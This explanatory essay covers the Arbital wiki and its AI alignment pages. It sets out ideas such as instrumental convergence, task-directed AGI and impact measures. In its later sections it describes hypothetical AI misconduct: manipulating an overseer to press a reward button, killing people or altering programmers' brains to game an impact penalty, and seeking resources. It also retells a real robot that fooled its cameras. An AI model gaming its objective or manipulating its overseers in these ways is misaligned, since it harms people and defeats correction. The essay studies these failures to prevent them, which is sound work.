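# Arbital and its AI alignment pages, 2015 to 2017

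## What Arbital was and the ideas its alignment pages assumed

Arbital was a wiki and a startup. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of artificial intelligence at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, had the idea and designed the product. Alexei Andreev wrote the code. They began in January 2015. Eric Rogstad and Stephanie Zolayvar joined around April 2016 and left early in 2017, and Andreev gave up the project at the end of 2017. The site held explanations of mathematics and a large group of pages on AI alignment, the problem of building very capable AI systems that do good rather than harm. Yudkowsky wrote most of the alignment pages. LessWrong, a discussion site he founded in 2009, has hosted them since 2025.

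Arbital was meant to be much more than a wiki about AI. In Arbital's *Solving online explanations*, Yudkowsky argued that Wikipedia is fine for looking up the population of Melbourne but poor at teaching Bayes's rule, the rule of probability for revising a belief given new evidence, because readers arrive knowing different things. An explanation that suits a programmer confuses a high school student, and one that suits the student bores a mathematician. Arbital would give each reader their own route through the material. Later, it would do for arguments what Wikipedia had done for facts, so that people could have each argument once, in one place. In *Arbital postmortem*, Andreev (2018) recalled five problems that the founders meant to solve roughly in order: explanations, debate, notifications, the rating of pages, and the rating of users.

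AI safety was the first subject they wanted to explain. But they doubted that a site about AI safety alone, with Yudkowsky as its main author, would ever be widely accepted, and in 2016 they turned to mathematics. The front page from August 2016 (Andreev 2015, in *Arbital*) offers intuitive math explanations and lists e-sports among future subjects, but does not mention AI.

### The setting and the people

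Yudkowsky first pitched the project to Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into earlier attempts to organize knowledge online, found many, nearly all of them defunct, and said no. He returned to the idea the following January after failing to find a better one for a startup, partly because he reasoned that at worst he would have built a tool for Yudkowsky alone. That is roughly what happened with the alignment pages. In 2017, after the mathematics and the debates had both failed to take off, Andreev reported in *What's up with Arbital?* that Yudkowsky was still writing about alignment there and relied heavily on the site's features.

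MIRI's research in those years was largely mathematics about idealized agents, such as what a program able to rewrite itself would leave unchanged. Most of it was hard for outsiders to follow, and LessWrong, the obvious place to explain it, was in decline. Around 2013 Yudkowsky had turned mainly to writing fan fiction, and Scott Alexander, another regular writer there, had moved to his own blog, Slate Star Codex. By 2015, according to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, activity on LessWrong was a fraction of its peak. It recovered only after the site relaunched in late 2017, just as Arbital was ending.

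Outsiders did have a book, *Superintelligence* (2014), by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Alexander, in *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, later called it a readable overview of what everyone had been thinking up to then. Yudkowsky (2015) admitted in *AI alignment*, the top page of Arbital's alignment section, that there was no good survey article, and referred newcomers to Bostrom.

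The LessWrong team's reading list, *Eliezer's Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* (2025), names three of Arbital's writers: Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Paul Christiano. Soares, also of MIRI, wrote much of the mathematics, including a guide to logarithms. Arbital's page index, *By Editor*, also lists the page on corrigibility (an AI's disposition to let its developers correct it) under his name. Christiano, an alignment researcher with a rather different view of the problem, also argued with Yudkowsky at length in the comments. The team's announcement, *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025), estimates that Yudkowsky wrote roughly a quarter of a million words, mostly on alignment but including some mathematics, which is about the length of two or three ordinary books. Some terms now linked with Arbital came from earlier work. "Genie" and "sovereign" are Bostrom's words,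 and Bostrom also wrote about instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different goals to call for similar means, in a 2012 paper that EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* lists as further reading.

### The alignment problem as Arbital stated it

Yudkowsky defined AI alignment as the study of how to build sufficiently advanced machine intelligences so that running them leads to good outcomes. He deliberately used "advanced" and "good" as placeholders for ideas still under debate. The word "alignment" comes from a comparison with rockets, which have to be pointed in a direction as well as built.

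Yudkowsky rejected the name "control problem" because it sounded to him as if the rocket already pointed the wrong way and somebody had to wrestle with it. He thought "AI safety" suggested a separate specialty, whereas engineers have no theory of "bridge safety" apart from the theory of building bridges that stay up. His first choice had been "value alignment theory", according to the page's revision history on LessWrong. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had coined "value alignment problem", and Yudkowsky kept that phrase for one part of the field, matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

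The bridge comparison implies that nobody can build a powerful AI first and make it behave afterwards, because getting good outcomes is part of the design from the start. A reader who thinks capability and steering are separable jobs therefore disagrees with Yudkowsky's definition itself.

### Agents, utility functions and maximizers

The alignment pages draw their picture of advanced AI from decision theory, the mathematical study of ideal choice, and centre it on the agent. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* describes an agent as doing X because it forecasts that X will lead to Y, and prefers Y to what it would get otherwise. Its example of such an agent in a narrow domain is a chess program that searches far ahead and picks its move based on where the game will end up.

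*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), an essay for Arbital, tries to bridge the wide gap between preferring some outcomes to others and attaching numbers to them. Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. They are about to get mushroom. They pay a penny to switch to pineapple, then accept free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. They end up with the pizza they would have had anyway, but a penny poorer. Any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented this loss.

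A ranking alone does not set exchange rates, so the essay goes on to trades. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, having lost 3 apples and gained nothing. No fixed exchange rate between apples and oranges is consistent with all three trades. An agent that avoids such losses behaves as if it gave everything it wants a consistent relative value. A utility function represents these values by giving each outcome a score. If an apple scores 1, an orange might score 2 and a plum 0.5. Only the proportions matter here, so doubling every score does not change what the agent does. The argument does not establish whether the agent should like fruit at all.

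Because actions rarely have certain results, the agent judges each action by its expected utility. It multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products. Yudkowsky and Andreev's *Expected utility agent* gives the example of an action with a 50% chance of an outcome worth 20, a 25% chance of one worth 35 and a 25% chance of one worth 45. Its expected utility is 0.5 × 20 + 0.25 × 35 + 0.25 × 45 = 30. The agent would choose this gamble over a certain outcome worth 29, but not over one worth 31. The scores can reflect selfish goals, altruistic goals or any others.

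In the pizza argument, the lost penny is a loss only to someone who would rather have kept it, and the creature with circular tastes did get, at each swap, the slice it preferred at that moment. Yudkowsky and Andreev also acknowledge that people make such incoherent choices in famous experiments, so general intelligence can evidently exist without coherence. They reply that perfect coherence takes too much computation even for machines, but that if an AI is so capable that no human can catch it wasting anything, humans have no better way to predict it than to treat it as a coherent agent. That seems right for a machine far above human ability, but for one near our own level it is an assumption, and many of the alignment pages depend on it.

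A maximizer is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The standard example is the machine in Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, whose utility rises linearly with the number of paperclips and how long each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. The machine need not be all-knowing, but it always takes the action it expects to lead to more paperclips, and no number is ever enough. Hardly anyone expects an AI with that literal goal. A reader's comment under the page explains that the term is shorthand for a system whose real goal, however complicated, misses what humans want, and which leaves a world as worthless to them as one full of paperclips.

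### Why very different goals lead to similar plans

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* claims that agents with widely different final goals will tend to choose similar means. It introduces the idea with a story about explorers who find huge metal pipes and superconducting cables on a distant planet. They would guess that somebody built them, even without knowing what for, because moving matter and energy efficiently helps with nearly every large project. The page then considers a paperclip maximizer, a diamond maximizer, an AI that wants one button to stay pressed for as long as possible, and a benevolent AI that wants a happy civilization among the stars. All four could use more matter and energy. Even the AI with the button would need matter to build a fortress around it and energy to keep the fortress in repair. AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued in "The Basic AI Drives"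 that AIs would tend to acquire resources.

Yudkowsky defined the claim semi-formally. He considered every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long that could serve as a workable utility function. A class of strategies, such as "gather more resources", is convergent if the best strategy an agent could find falls in that class for at least 90% of those programs. He said the 90% was arbitrary, and he did not propose running the count. He asked only whether the figure would intuitively seem to be that high, so the definition makes the claim clear but the evidence for it is still a matter of judgment.

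Convergence does not require a built-in drive. People on aeroplanes have all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they had a ticket-buying drive. So engineers could not make a maximizer harmless by finding and deleting its "resource drive", since it may have no such part.

A convergent strategy must also be the best one available, not just one that helps. A $20,000 flight to San Francisco gets the traveller there, but a $400 ticket is a better choice. Yudkowsky used this point against a hopeful argument about AI and trade. Dealing honestly with humans would bring a paperclip maximizer more paperclips than doing nothing. But if it could instead make 10^55 of them by spreading as fast as possible and ignoring property rights, then respecting property is not a convergent strategy, however useful it may be to weaker parties.

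The claim is also about defaults. Yudkowsky's point was that designers could build an AI that does not gather resources, but they would have to do so on purpose. He distinguished this from a forecast about any particular laboratory. The distinction matters because no laboratory draws its system's goals at random from a pool of short programs, so applying a claim about possible agents to the ones people actually build takes a further argument.

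### What survives when an agent rewrites itself

An agent that can change its own code or build a successor might not keep the properties its designers gave it. Arbital's *Reflective stability* calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it would choose only changes or successors that preserve its way of thinking in that respect. A paperclip maximizer is reflectively stable in its goal. It would not build a successor that cared about something else, because that successor would make fewer paperclips.

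A satisficer can lose its limits in a single step, even though the design sounds safer than a maximizer. It accepts any action whose expected score reaches a set threshold, instead of looking for the best one. It will agree to build another satisficer, but it may equally agree to build a maximizer, because a maximizer can also be expected to reach the threshold. Nothing in the satisficer's way of choosing counts against that option.

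As the paperclip case shows, bad properties can be as stable as good ones, so stability is not good in itself. A designer can use it to predict whether a property will last.

### Oracles, genies and sovereigns

Bostrom sorted possible advanced AIs into types, and Arbital's pages constantly use his terms. *Superintelligence 15*, a December 2014 post for a LessWrong reading group on his book, defines them. An oracle only answers questions; a pocket calculator is a very narrow one. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for the next. A sovereign acts in the world on its own judgment, possibly in pursuit of very long-range goals. Bostrom thought the distinction between genies and sovereigns was slight. Each type could more or less imitate the others, and he did not think it was obvious how they ranked in safety, since a genie or an oracle leaves great power with whoever gives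 the orders.

Yudkowsky had long been sceptical of the idea that an oracle would be safe because it has no goals. He argued that to give good answers, an oracle must choose what to find out and how to think about it, which already requires goals. Arbital's *Oracle* treats oracles as one kind of genie. Yudkowsky preferred a drier name for genies, task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with abilities across many domains). *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) reported that by March 2016, MIRI and related organizations had become more interested in sponsoring technical work on AIs of this type.

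## How the alignment pages were built and organized

A typical Arbital page explained one concept and left related concepts to their own pages, so readers needed ways to move between pages and to tell which ones they were ready for. *Arbital features* (Andreev, 2015) described the tools the site gave them for this.

### The parts of a page

Each page had a title and a one-line teaser, which Arbital called "clickbait". The site showed the teaser wherever it listed the page, to help readers decide whether to open it. Many teasers are rough definitions. Others are jokes, such as "I can't let you do that, Dave" for corrigibility, a reference to the disobedient computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

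Hovering over a link to another Arbital page showed a summary of that page, so readers could check a forgotten term without losing their place. The summary was the page's first paragraph by default, but according to *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong*, authors could write their own. If they wrote several, perhaps a brief one and a technical one, the preview showed them as tabs. Authors could also mention a concept before explaining it by using a redlink, which, as on Wikipedia, pointed to an unwritten page. The top page by Yudkowsky seems to have had two redlinks, one for Stuart Russell and one for how fast an AI might gain in capability.

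Arbital organized its pages as parents and children. A child was supposed to be an essential part of its parent, as addition and subtraction are of arithmetic. Editors used tags for looser connections. In Andreev's example, the chapters of a chemistry textbook are its children, but a review of the textbook is only tagged with it. Editors also used tags for maintenance, such as marking a page as out of date or in need of examples.

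A lens was an alternative version of a page for readers with a different background, shown as a tab. The main page on derivatives might use limits and formal notation, while a lens might explain derivatives with tangents and many pictures. Arbital's page on lenses describes a reader who comes across the page on the *Orthogonality Thesis*, the claim that an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal, and gets confused. If that page has a simpler lens, the reader can switch to it, get the gist, and then decide whether the technical version is worth reading.

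Requisites were the most ambitious part. Any page could serve as a requisite, a unit of knowledge that other pages required or taught. Arbital explained that the site recorded each requisite as "not known", "known" or "wanted" for each reader, starting from "not known". It used these records to build a guided sequence of pages for each reader. For example, someone who wanted to learn about integrals but did not know derivatives would start with a page that taught derivatives, because the page on integrals required them. Once the reader had worked through that page, the site would count derivatives as known. Questionnaires along the way let readers say what else they wanted, and the path changed accordingly.

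Readers could also attach a comment to a specific passage, so that others could see what it was about. Replies appeared below the comment they answered. Andreev asked people with several points to post them separately, to keep each thread on one subject.

The alignment pages used only some of these features. The site's page tree lists lenses as children of the pages they re-explain. Judging by their titles, only three alignment pages were lenses: an introduction to mindcrime (the worry that an AI's computations might contain suffering minds), a technical tutorial on ontology identification, and a dialogue about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction. The alignment pages had no set reading order, whereas Bayes's rule had a guide with paths through it and a page at the end congratulating readers.

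### From the top page to a leaf

Yudkowsky began the top page, *AI alignment*, in March 2015 and was still revising it in January 2017. It has 46 child pages. One of them, *Task-directed AGI*, is about AI that carries out limited orders from its users. That page's children include *Low impact*, which is about the open problem of getting such an AI to do its task with as few side effects as possible. *Low impact* has two children, *Abortable plans* and *Shutdown utility function*. The second has no children and is about an AI whose only task is to switch itself off harmlessly, without, for example, first building other agents to make absolutely sure that it stays off.

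Each step down this route narrows the problem, starting with how to get good outcomes from any advanced AI and ending with how to build an AI that only has to stop. A researcher with no idea how to solve the first problem might still make progress on the last.

The structure is not strictly a tree, because a page can have several parents. *Task-directed AGI* appears under the top page and again under *Strategic AGI typology*, which sorts advanced AIs into broad kinds. *Paperclip maximizer* belongs to both *Instrumental convergence* and the *Orthogonality Thesis*. A hand count of the tree that takes each title once gives 197 pages below the top one. The six largest branches are these, with each branch's head page included in its total:

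| Branch | Pages | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of (advanced) agents | 37 | What very capable agents would be like |
| Advanced safety | 28 | Rules of method, and general ways for designs to fail |
| Task-directed AGI | 20 | AI that carries out bounded orders |
| Corrigibility | 13 | AI that accepts correction and shutdown |
| Principles in AI alignment | 11 | Broad design goals, such as understanding what goes on inside the AI |
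| Vingean reflection | 10 | Agents reasoning about smarter versions of themselves |

*Strategic AGI typology* would come third with 23 pages, but 20 of those are the task-directed pages already counted. The first four branches in the table hold 98 pages, half of the total, and the largest covers what advanced agents are like rather than how to build a safe one. Of the top page's 46 children, 26 have no children of their own. *AI arms races*, which has the one-sentence teaser "AI arms races are bad", is at the same level of the tree as the theory of agents.

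These figures are a rough guide to where the effort went, because a stub counts as much as a long essay and the total includes a "playpen" for trying out the editor.

Authorship is harder to count. Arbital's index of pages by editor, which survives on a mirror site, gives one author's name under each title. The mirror's copy has lost the editors' names that headed its lists, and many pages appear more than once. Counting only the first long list avoids most of the repeats. It credits about 70 alignment pages to Yudkowsky and one, *Corrigibility*, to Soares. These pages are roughly a third of the tree and not a random sample, since the list apparently reflects what one editor had worked on. Naming one author per page also leaves out anyone else who edited it. Even so, the 70 to 1 ratio is strong evidence that Yudkowsky wrote most of the domain.

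The count leaves out some of the site's alignment writing. Arbital's index by likes includes posts by Christiano, such as *Modeling AI control with humans*, that were not part of this tree.

Newcomers had little help in deciding where to begin. An earlier version of the top page gave them two options, a plain bulleted list of topics or browsing. By 2017 Yudkowsky had warned that the list was out of date. He had also drafted an outline that grouped the subject into key terms, factual claims, principles, methods and open problems, but he left it in markup that hid it on the published page. Under the page, a reader called Adnll asked which of two books to start with, *The AI-Foom Debate* or Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, neither of which was on Arbital.

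### Rules of method

The *Advanced safety* branch includes pages about how to think about alignment. In Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, Yudkowsky began from a remark by the security expert Bruce Schneier that engineers think about how to make things work, while security people think about how to make them fail. Schneier once heard about a liquid that owners could paint on their valuables as proof of ownership. He thought it would be better to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. MIRI's *AI Risk and the Security Mindset* retells this story and says that people writing about safe AI too often ask how a solution will work, when they should ask how it will fail.

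Yudkowsky's example was the proposal to control several AIs by setting them against one another. He wrote that people who suggested such a scheme just imagined the AIs giving up, without going through the ways the AIs might defeat the scheme. He also took a warning from cryptography, where anyone can invent a code that they cannot break themselves, and the only real test is to let the best cryptographers attack it for years. The comparison applies even if the AI is not hostile, because a capable system searching for a high score can find a hole in its instructions.

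Arbital's *Methodology of foreseeable difficulties* adds that designers have to look for some failures before any system shows them. Yudkowsky expected many cases in which an AI would behave well until its abilities passed some threshold, then behave worse. Suppose designers build an AI to produce smiles. While it is weak, its best method may be to please people. A far more capable version might cover the planet with microscopic smiley faces, which another page in the domain uses as an example of what people overlook. The weak version had never thought of this plan, so designers would have found nothing wrong even if they could read its every thought.

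Sceptics often reply that they will deal with problems when they arise. A more serious objection is that problems predicted by argument may not be the ones real systems turn out to have. MIRI, for example, worked on how a program can reason about itself, but nobody had clearly described a stage of AI development at which failing to understand such reasoning would lead to catastrophe. That description would have supported the case for the work and defined the problem more exactly. The domain had a rule that authors who predicted a difficulty should say what kind of AI, or what level of intelligence, would first produce it. But the prediction still cannot be tested until someone builds an AI of that kind.

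The objection is stronger now that researchers have capable systems to experiment on. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) treats future AIs as scaled-up versions of current models, at least to some extent, so people can develop and test safety techniques on existing ones. It expresses doubt that an approach with no sign of working on current models will succeed on later ones.

Whether this defeats Yudkowsky's rule depends on how abruptly behaviour changes as ability grows. If a difficulty first appears in a mild form, experiments on present systems are better evidence than argument, and a predicted problem that never shows up in them is probably not real. If the difficulty appears all at once, the rule predicts that present systems will behave well. But then no present system could count against the prediction, and a real danger would look the same as an imaginary one until very late. That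 seems a good reason to be less confident in such predictions than their detail suggests, though it is not a reason to stop making them.

*Methodology of unbounded analysis* separates problems that researchers could solve with unlimited computing power from those they could not solve even then. Chess is in the first group, because a program with enough computing power could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to its end. No real computer can do that, but the remaining difficulty is the amount of computation required. The second group includes Yudkowsky's question of how to build an agent that makes as much diamond as possible in an otherwise complicated world, given vast computing power. A designer might define diamond as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. But the agent could come to describe the world in terms that do not include atoms, and then its goal would no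 longer clearly refer to anything, however much computing power it had.

An idealized agent may also lack problems that every real machine has. AIXI, a mathematical design for a superintelligent agent with unlimited computing power, sits outside the world it acts on, and only observations and actions pass between them. A real computer is part of the world and can damage its own hardware. The domain had a page on this defect, *Cartesian agent*, so its writers knew they had to check what their idealizations left out.

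The rule to flag load-bearing premises is for people defending a plan. If a critic says the plan will fail because of X, and its author replies that Y and Z address X, the author should clearly mark Y and Z as essential to the plan. For example, suppose the plan is to keep an AI on a computer with no network connection. A critic points out that the AI might talk its operators into letting it out, and the author replies that the AI will only give them yes-or-no answers. The plan now depends on that restriction, so it should be marked for anyone who later considers relaxing it for convenience.

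Pessimists also have assumptions to flag, such as the idea that an advanced AI will behave as a coherent agent. A reader who reaches an alignment page from a search engine may not realize how much its conclusion depends on that assumption.

### Words with special meanings

The alignment pages often used ordinary words in unusual senses. *Linguistic conventions in value alignment* covered how and why to use words precisely in this field, and a glossary collected the special terms. Arbital's guidelines called for a glossary page for any everyday word used in a special sense. An extreme example is "paperclip", which in the alignment domain means any arrangement of matter that people would find worthless even from a very broad-minded point of view.

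In the phrase "value alignment", "value" is a placeholder for whatever goals the speaker has for the future of intelligent life, much like "good" in Yudkowsky's definition of alignment. "Beneficial" works the same way, and its teaser begins "Really actually good". Someone who cares only about happiness and someone who also cares about truth can thus discuss whether a design would produce value without first settling their ethics.

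The pages under *Value* give several possible meanings of the word. One is the philosopher William Frankena's list of things worth having for their own sake, which includes life, health, pleasure and knowledge. Another is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, the proposal that an AI should do what humans would want if they knew what the AI knew, thought as fast as it did and understood themselves.

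The placeholder "value" is useful when a question does not depend on what the word stands for. For example, researchers can study how to keep an AI's goals stable without knowing which goals are good. But when they have to choose the goals, they may use the same word without noticing that they disagree. One person may want an AI that makes everyone happy and another may want an AI that leaves people to run their own lives, and both can say sincerely that it should promote value.

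For a few terms, authors went further and wrote guarded definitions, which they kept narrow because they expected people to stretch the word.

### Compared with a blog post or a journal paper

Arbital authors could link to background that a blog post would have to explain or assume readers already knew. For example, the arguments about instrumental convergence and orthogonality both use the paperclip maximizer, which is explained on a single page. Improving that page helped every argument that relied on it. Small pages also made it easier to say exactly what one meant. In a dispute over a safety proposal, someone could link to *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the page on what to expect after patching an agent's goals to rule out one bad solution, instead of explaining the idea again. Comments could attach to a single passage, so a critic could dispute one step of an essay without answering all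 of it.

The same design made a long argument harder to follow, and probably harder to check. The case that advanced AI is dangerous by default draws on orthogonality, instrumental convergence, the complexity of human values and other ideas, each with its own page, so readers have to put the steps together themselves. Even if every page is sound, the argument might still fail at an unwritten step between two of them. Such a gap is easier to notice in an essay or paper that goes from premises to conclusion.

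Arbital also had no substitute for a journal's referees. Its reviewers helped writers improve their pages and graded the results from "stub" up to "A-Class", but the top grade meant that a page was well written and essentially complete, not that its claims were true. Likes did not measure truth either, since Andreev told readers to like a page that did its job well even if they disagreed with its conclusion. Approval votes came closer, and the page on foreseeable difficulties included one on its own method. But a vote among interested readers was a much weaker test than the years of expert attack that Yudkowsky wanted for safety schemes.

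Arbital's pages were also awkward to cite because their authors kept changing the text and sometimes the titles. The page now called *Pivotal act*, for example, appears in the mirror's index as *Pivotal event*. A published paper keeps its title and wording, and a blog post usually does, but someone who cited an Arbital page in 2015 could not count on a reader finding the same text there two years later.

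## Task-directed AGI and its open problems

Arbital suggested that it might be wiser to give the first AGIs only jobs that end. Its page *Task-directed AGI* defines this kind of AI as "an AGI intended to follow a series of human-originated orders", each of limited scope. An order has limited scope if a bounded amount of effort and resources is enough to carry it out. Painting one car meets this condition, but making the world as pink as possible does not, because more paint would always make it pinker. Bostrom called a task AGI a genie, as opposed to a sovereign.

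Arbital gave four reasons why a task AGI might be easier to make safe than a sovereign. A task AGI can ask its users questions before and during the work, which helps if it notices that something is ambiguous. Its designers may be able to limit its power, because a limited job does not need unlimited ability, while a sovereign would presumably improve itself as far as it could. Its tasks end, provided it does not keep rating a finished job higher the more effort it puts in. Its goal may also be simpler to describe. Explaining to an AI how to cure cancer without killing patients or causing other harm is difficult, but perhaps less difficult than explaining everything that people value. The users would still have to find tasks narrow enough to describe and important enough to matter in the very long run (Arbital called these pivotal acts).

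Yudkowsky thought that task-directed AGI might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". An earlier version of the page mentioned the worry that even this reduction was an illusion.

Limiting an AI's power, for instance, is harder than it sounds. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* pointed out that a general intelligence has no separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so designers cannot build the two to different standards. Yudkowsky was also sceptical of proposals to keep an AI unambitious by removing its "drive" or "emotion", because they seemed to him to assume something other than an agent that picks actions by expected utility. Because more power helps with nearly any goal, designers would have to stop the AI from seeking it in many different contexts. One possible limit was the "behaviorist genie", an AI that models human minds barely or not at all but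 understands materials well enough, perhaps, to invent nanotechnology (machines built at the scale of molecules). Such an AI would presumably be worse at manipulating people.

The stated drawback of a task AGI is moral hazard, the temptation for its users to misuse it. This temptation lasts as long as anyone gives the AGI orders, whereas with a sovereign it comes mainly during development, when the programmers may not yet have any special power over other people. None of the four reasons addresses this, because an AI that does exactly what its users ask, with no side effects, will also do so for bad users.

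Yudkowsky nevertheless advised people to think about sovereigns first. He believed that many important problems only become obvious when one imagines an AI acting entirely on its own judgment, and that people who start with task AGI discard problems too early. He advised them to list everything that could go wrong with a sovereign, then check whether a particular task design makes each problem easier. This is odd advice for designing an AI with a limited task, but it fits his rule of looking for failures before they occur. However, someone who follows it will approach every modest design with a long list of problems drawn from the most ambitious one, and may not notice which of them no longer apply.

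### Painting all the cars pink

In March 2016 Yudkowsky published a list of open problems in task AGI that he thought might be ready for technical work. His running example was an AI that people can safely ask to paint all the cars on Earth pink.

The difficulty is getting it to do just that. It should not fill all the space it can reach with tiny pink cars, or paint everything pink in case some of it counts as a car. It should not use white paint because white is cheaper and looks pink under pink light. If it builds nanomachines to do the painting, they should stop copying themselves once the last car is done. It should not run over people standing next to the cars, use poisonous paint, or build a second AI that does any of these things. It should not seek more ability or resources than the job needs, and it should ask before developing new technology for the job.

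He suggested three ways to make progress on parts of this problem. Researchers could look for examples in existing machine learning, build toy models in the hope of finding something experts had not predicted, or analyse an idealized agent precisely enough for others to check the conclusions.

MIRI put considerable effort into the idea. Taylor and colleagues (2016) posed a similar problem, asking how to specify the goal of finding a cure for Parkinson's disease "without doing anything drastic". They noted that naive attempts to specify such goals usually reward unintended behaviour. A newsletter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, reported that half of MIRI's research team would work on the 2016 agenda while the other half continued with the mathematics of idealized agents.

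### Getting the goal across

Suppose a user holds a picture of a pink car in front of a webcam and tells the AI to "do this". The AI receives only a grid of pixels. It might conclude that it should get more pink pixels into its camera, make the programmer show it more pictures, or make people photograph cars.

Christiano described in a comment how something similar had already happened with a robot, a story he had heard from Chelsea Finn, who worked on robot learning. The researchers first demonstrated the behaviour they wanted, which Christiano thought was putting a block into a slot. They trained the robot to recognize success, and then trained it to do whatever it would recognize as success. The robot moved the block to a place where it appeared on the cameras to be in the slot, although it was actually far away. Christiano believed they fixed this by adding data on the robot's joint positions.

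The story is second-hand. Christiano was unsure of some details and warned that it did not illustrate the full difficulty. But it is better evidence than another thought experiment, because nobody intended the failure. The repair was easy because people could see where the block was. With a more capable system and a less visible task, they might see only what the cameras showed.

In Yudkowsky's own version of the problem, User1 waves strawberries and other objects in front of a webcam, and User2, in a control room, presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. Later the AI will choose the objects itself while User2 goes on pressing the button. Two goals fit the training equally well, "strawberries" and "events that make User2 press the button". An AI with the second goal could study User2's psychology and find ways to get the button pressed without strawberries. Yudkowsky called the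 problem "look where I'm pointing, not at my finger". He suggested tying the goal to a simple, direct relation between the object and the button, and forbidding that relation to pass through User2. This relies on the strong assumption that the AI's model of the world has identifiable parts for the object, the button and the person.

Examples can mislead an AI even when nobody is there to manipulate. In one case, someone wants an AI to recognize camouflaged tanks and gives it pictures of tanks and of empty forests, but all the tank pictures were taken on sunny days and all the forest pictures on cloudy ones. The AI could learn "camouflaged tanks", "sunny days" or just "brighter pixels", and the last is by far the simplest. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to detect that several fairly simple answers fit and ask the user which one was right, rather than settle for the simplest. He called this identifying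 ambiguous inductions. The first of the four reasons for preferring task AGI depends on it, because an AI will not ask the user about an ambiguity it has not detected.

### Staying close to the examples

An AI could also treat anything unfamiliar with suspicion. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* explains this with a guessing game. Someone has a kind of number in mind and says yes to 3, 5, 13 and 19 but no to 4, 14 and 28. The simplest rule that fits is "all odd numbers", but that rule also accepts −1 and 9 to the power of 999, which resemble the examples only in being odd. "Odd numbers between 3 and 19" is still simple and accepts only nine numbers, and "prime numbers between 3 and 19" accepts seven. "Only 3, 5, 13 and 19" accepts just the four examples, but Arbital ruled it out as not simple. A conservative concept is fairly simple and accepts as little as possible.

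Emma Borhanian, commenting on the open-problems list, asked whether a list of four numbers is more complicated than a rule about primes, given that the rule needs a definition of "prime". Simplicity depends on which ideas the AI already has, so two AIs with different histories could draw different boundaries around the same examples.

In Arbital's main example, an AI has to make a burrito that is safe to eat, after seeing five burritos and five other things. A simple rule for telling them apart will probably not include poison, because none of the examples was poisonous. If the user added a burrito laced with botulinum toxin and labeled it as wrong, the AI might avoid botulinum but still use ricin, and an AI that had learned about both might use radioactive iodine. With a conservative concept, the user would not have to think of every poison. Five good burritos would be enough if the AI made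 its sixth very similar to them. The concept has to cover actual burritos rather than pictures of them, because a poisoned burrito and a safe one can look identical.

Plans can be conservative too. An AI that plans conservatively and has seen people cook burritos would buy ingredients and cook them, even if it could assemble a burrito from molecules. If the unusual method had an advantage, the AI could ask the user to approve that step.

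One reader asked whether a conservative concept was just a classifier (a program that sorts things into categories) with a especially strong emphasis on avoiding false positives. Another wrote this as a formula in which wrongly accepting an object is penalized 100 times as heavily as wrongly rejecting one, with a further penalty for complicated rules. But the formula penalizes mistakes only on the labelled examples. If no example is poisonous, a broad rule that would accept poison and a narrow rule that would reject it can both classify every example correctly. The formula then favors the simpler rule, which is likely to be the broad one. The reply on Arbital was roughly that the examples may be ambiguous in ways the users do not know about, so the AI may have no way to work out what they meant and should stay very close to what they approved.

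Arbital did not claim that conservatism would work on its own. An AI that searched hard through the options that count as conservative might still find a dangerous one. A second rule could reject any option that is the only conservative one with some special property the AI was searching for. But then any event the AI planned might count as special just because the AI had planned it.

### Low impact and abortable plans

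A low-impact AI would avoid large side effects of any kind, so its designers would not have to teach it which side effects are bad. Arbital's *Low impact* starts with the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full. A low-impact AI would fill the cauldron while disturbing as little else as possible. The hope is that "big" is a much simpler idea than "bad", which depends on everything people care about. A list of forbidden effects would also go out of date whenever the AI learned to affect something new.

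Yudkowsky wrote in *Safe impact measure* that an impact measure must register every change to anything a human might care about, but must not flag so many changes that no plan counts as low impact. The most obvious measure, counting how many things an action affects, fails the second requirement. Moving a thumb changes the gravitational pull on atoms across the galaxy by a tiny amount, so every action affects everything and gets the same penalty, and the AI would behave as if it had no penalty. Worse, it might behave well in training, while its picture of the world was too crude to include these tiny effects, and stop once it understood physics.

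A better measure would take the size of each change into account. Arbital supposed that there was some sensible distance between any two possible outcomes, and made the penalty for a plan proportional to

E[ distance(outcome if the AI does nothing, outcome if it follows the plan) ],

where E stands for the expected value, the average weighted by probability. Defining such a distance is already difficult, because it has to keep working when the AI stops thinking in terms of atoms and starts thinking in terms of quarks. But even with a good definition, the penalty can produce terrible plans.

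An AI that cures cancer lowers the world's death rate, which moves the outcome away from the one in which it did nothing. It can reduce its penalty by killing enough other people to bring the death rate back up, which Arbital called an offsetting action. The weather causes a different problem. Because small disturbances grow, any action eventually moves most of the air in the atmosphere somewhere else. If painting the cars by hand already has a distance of a million for this reason, painting them and also steering a hurricane into a city might have a distance of about a million too. The AI could also reduce its penalty by altering its programmers' brains so that they act as they would have without it, or by spreading across galaxies to keep everything there as it would have been.

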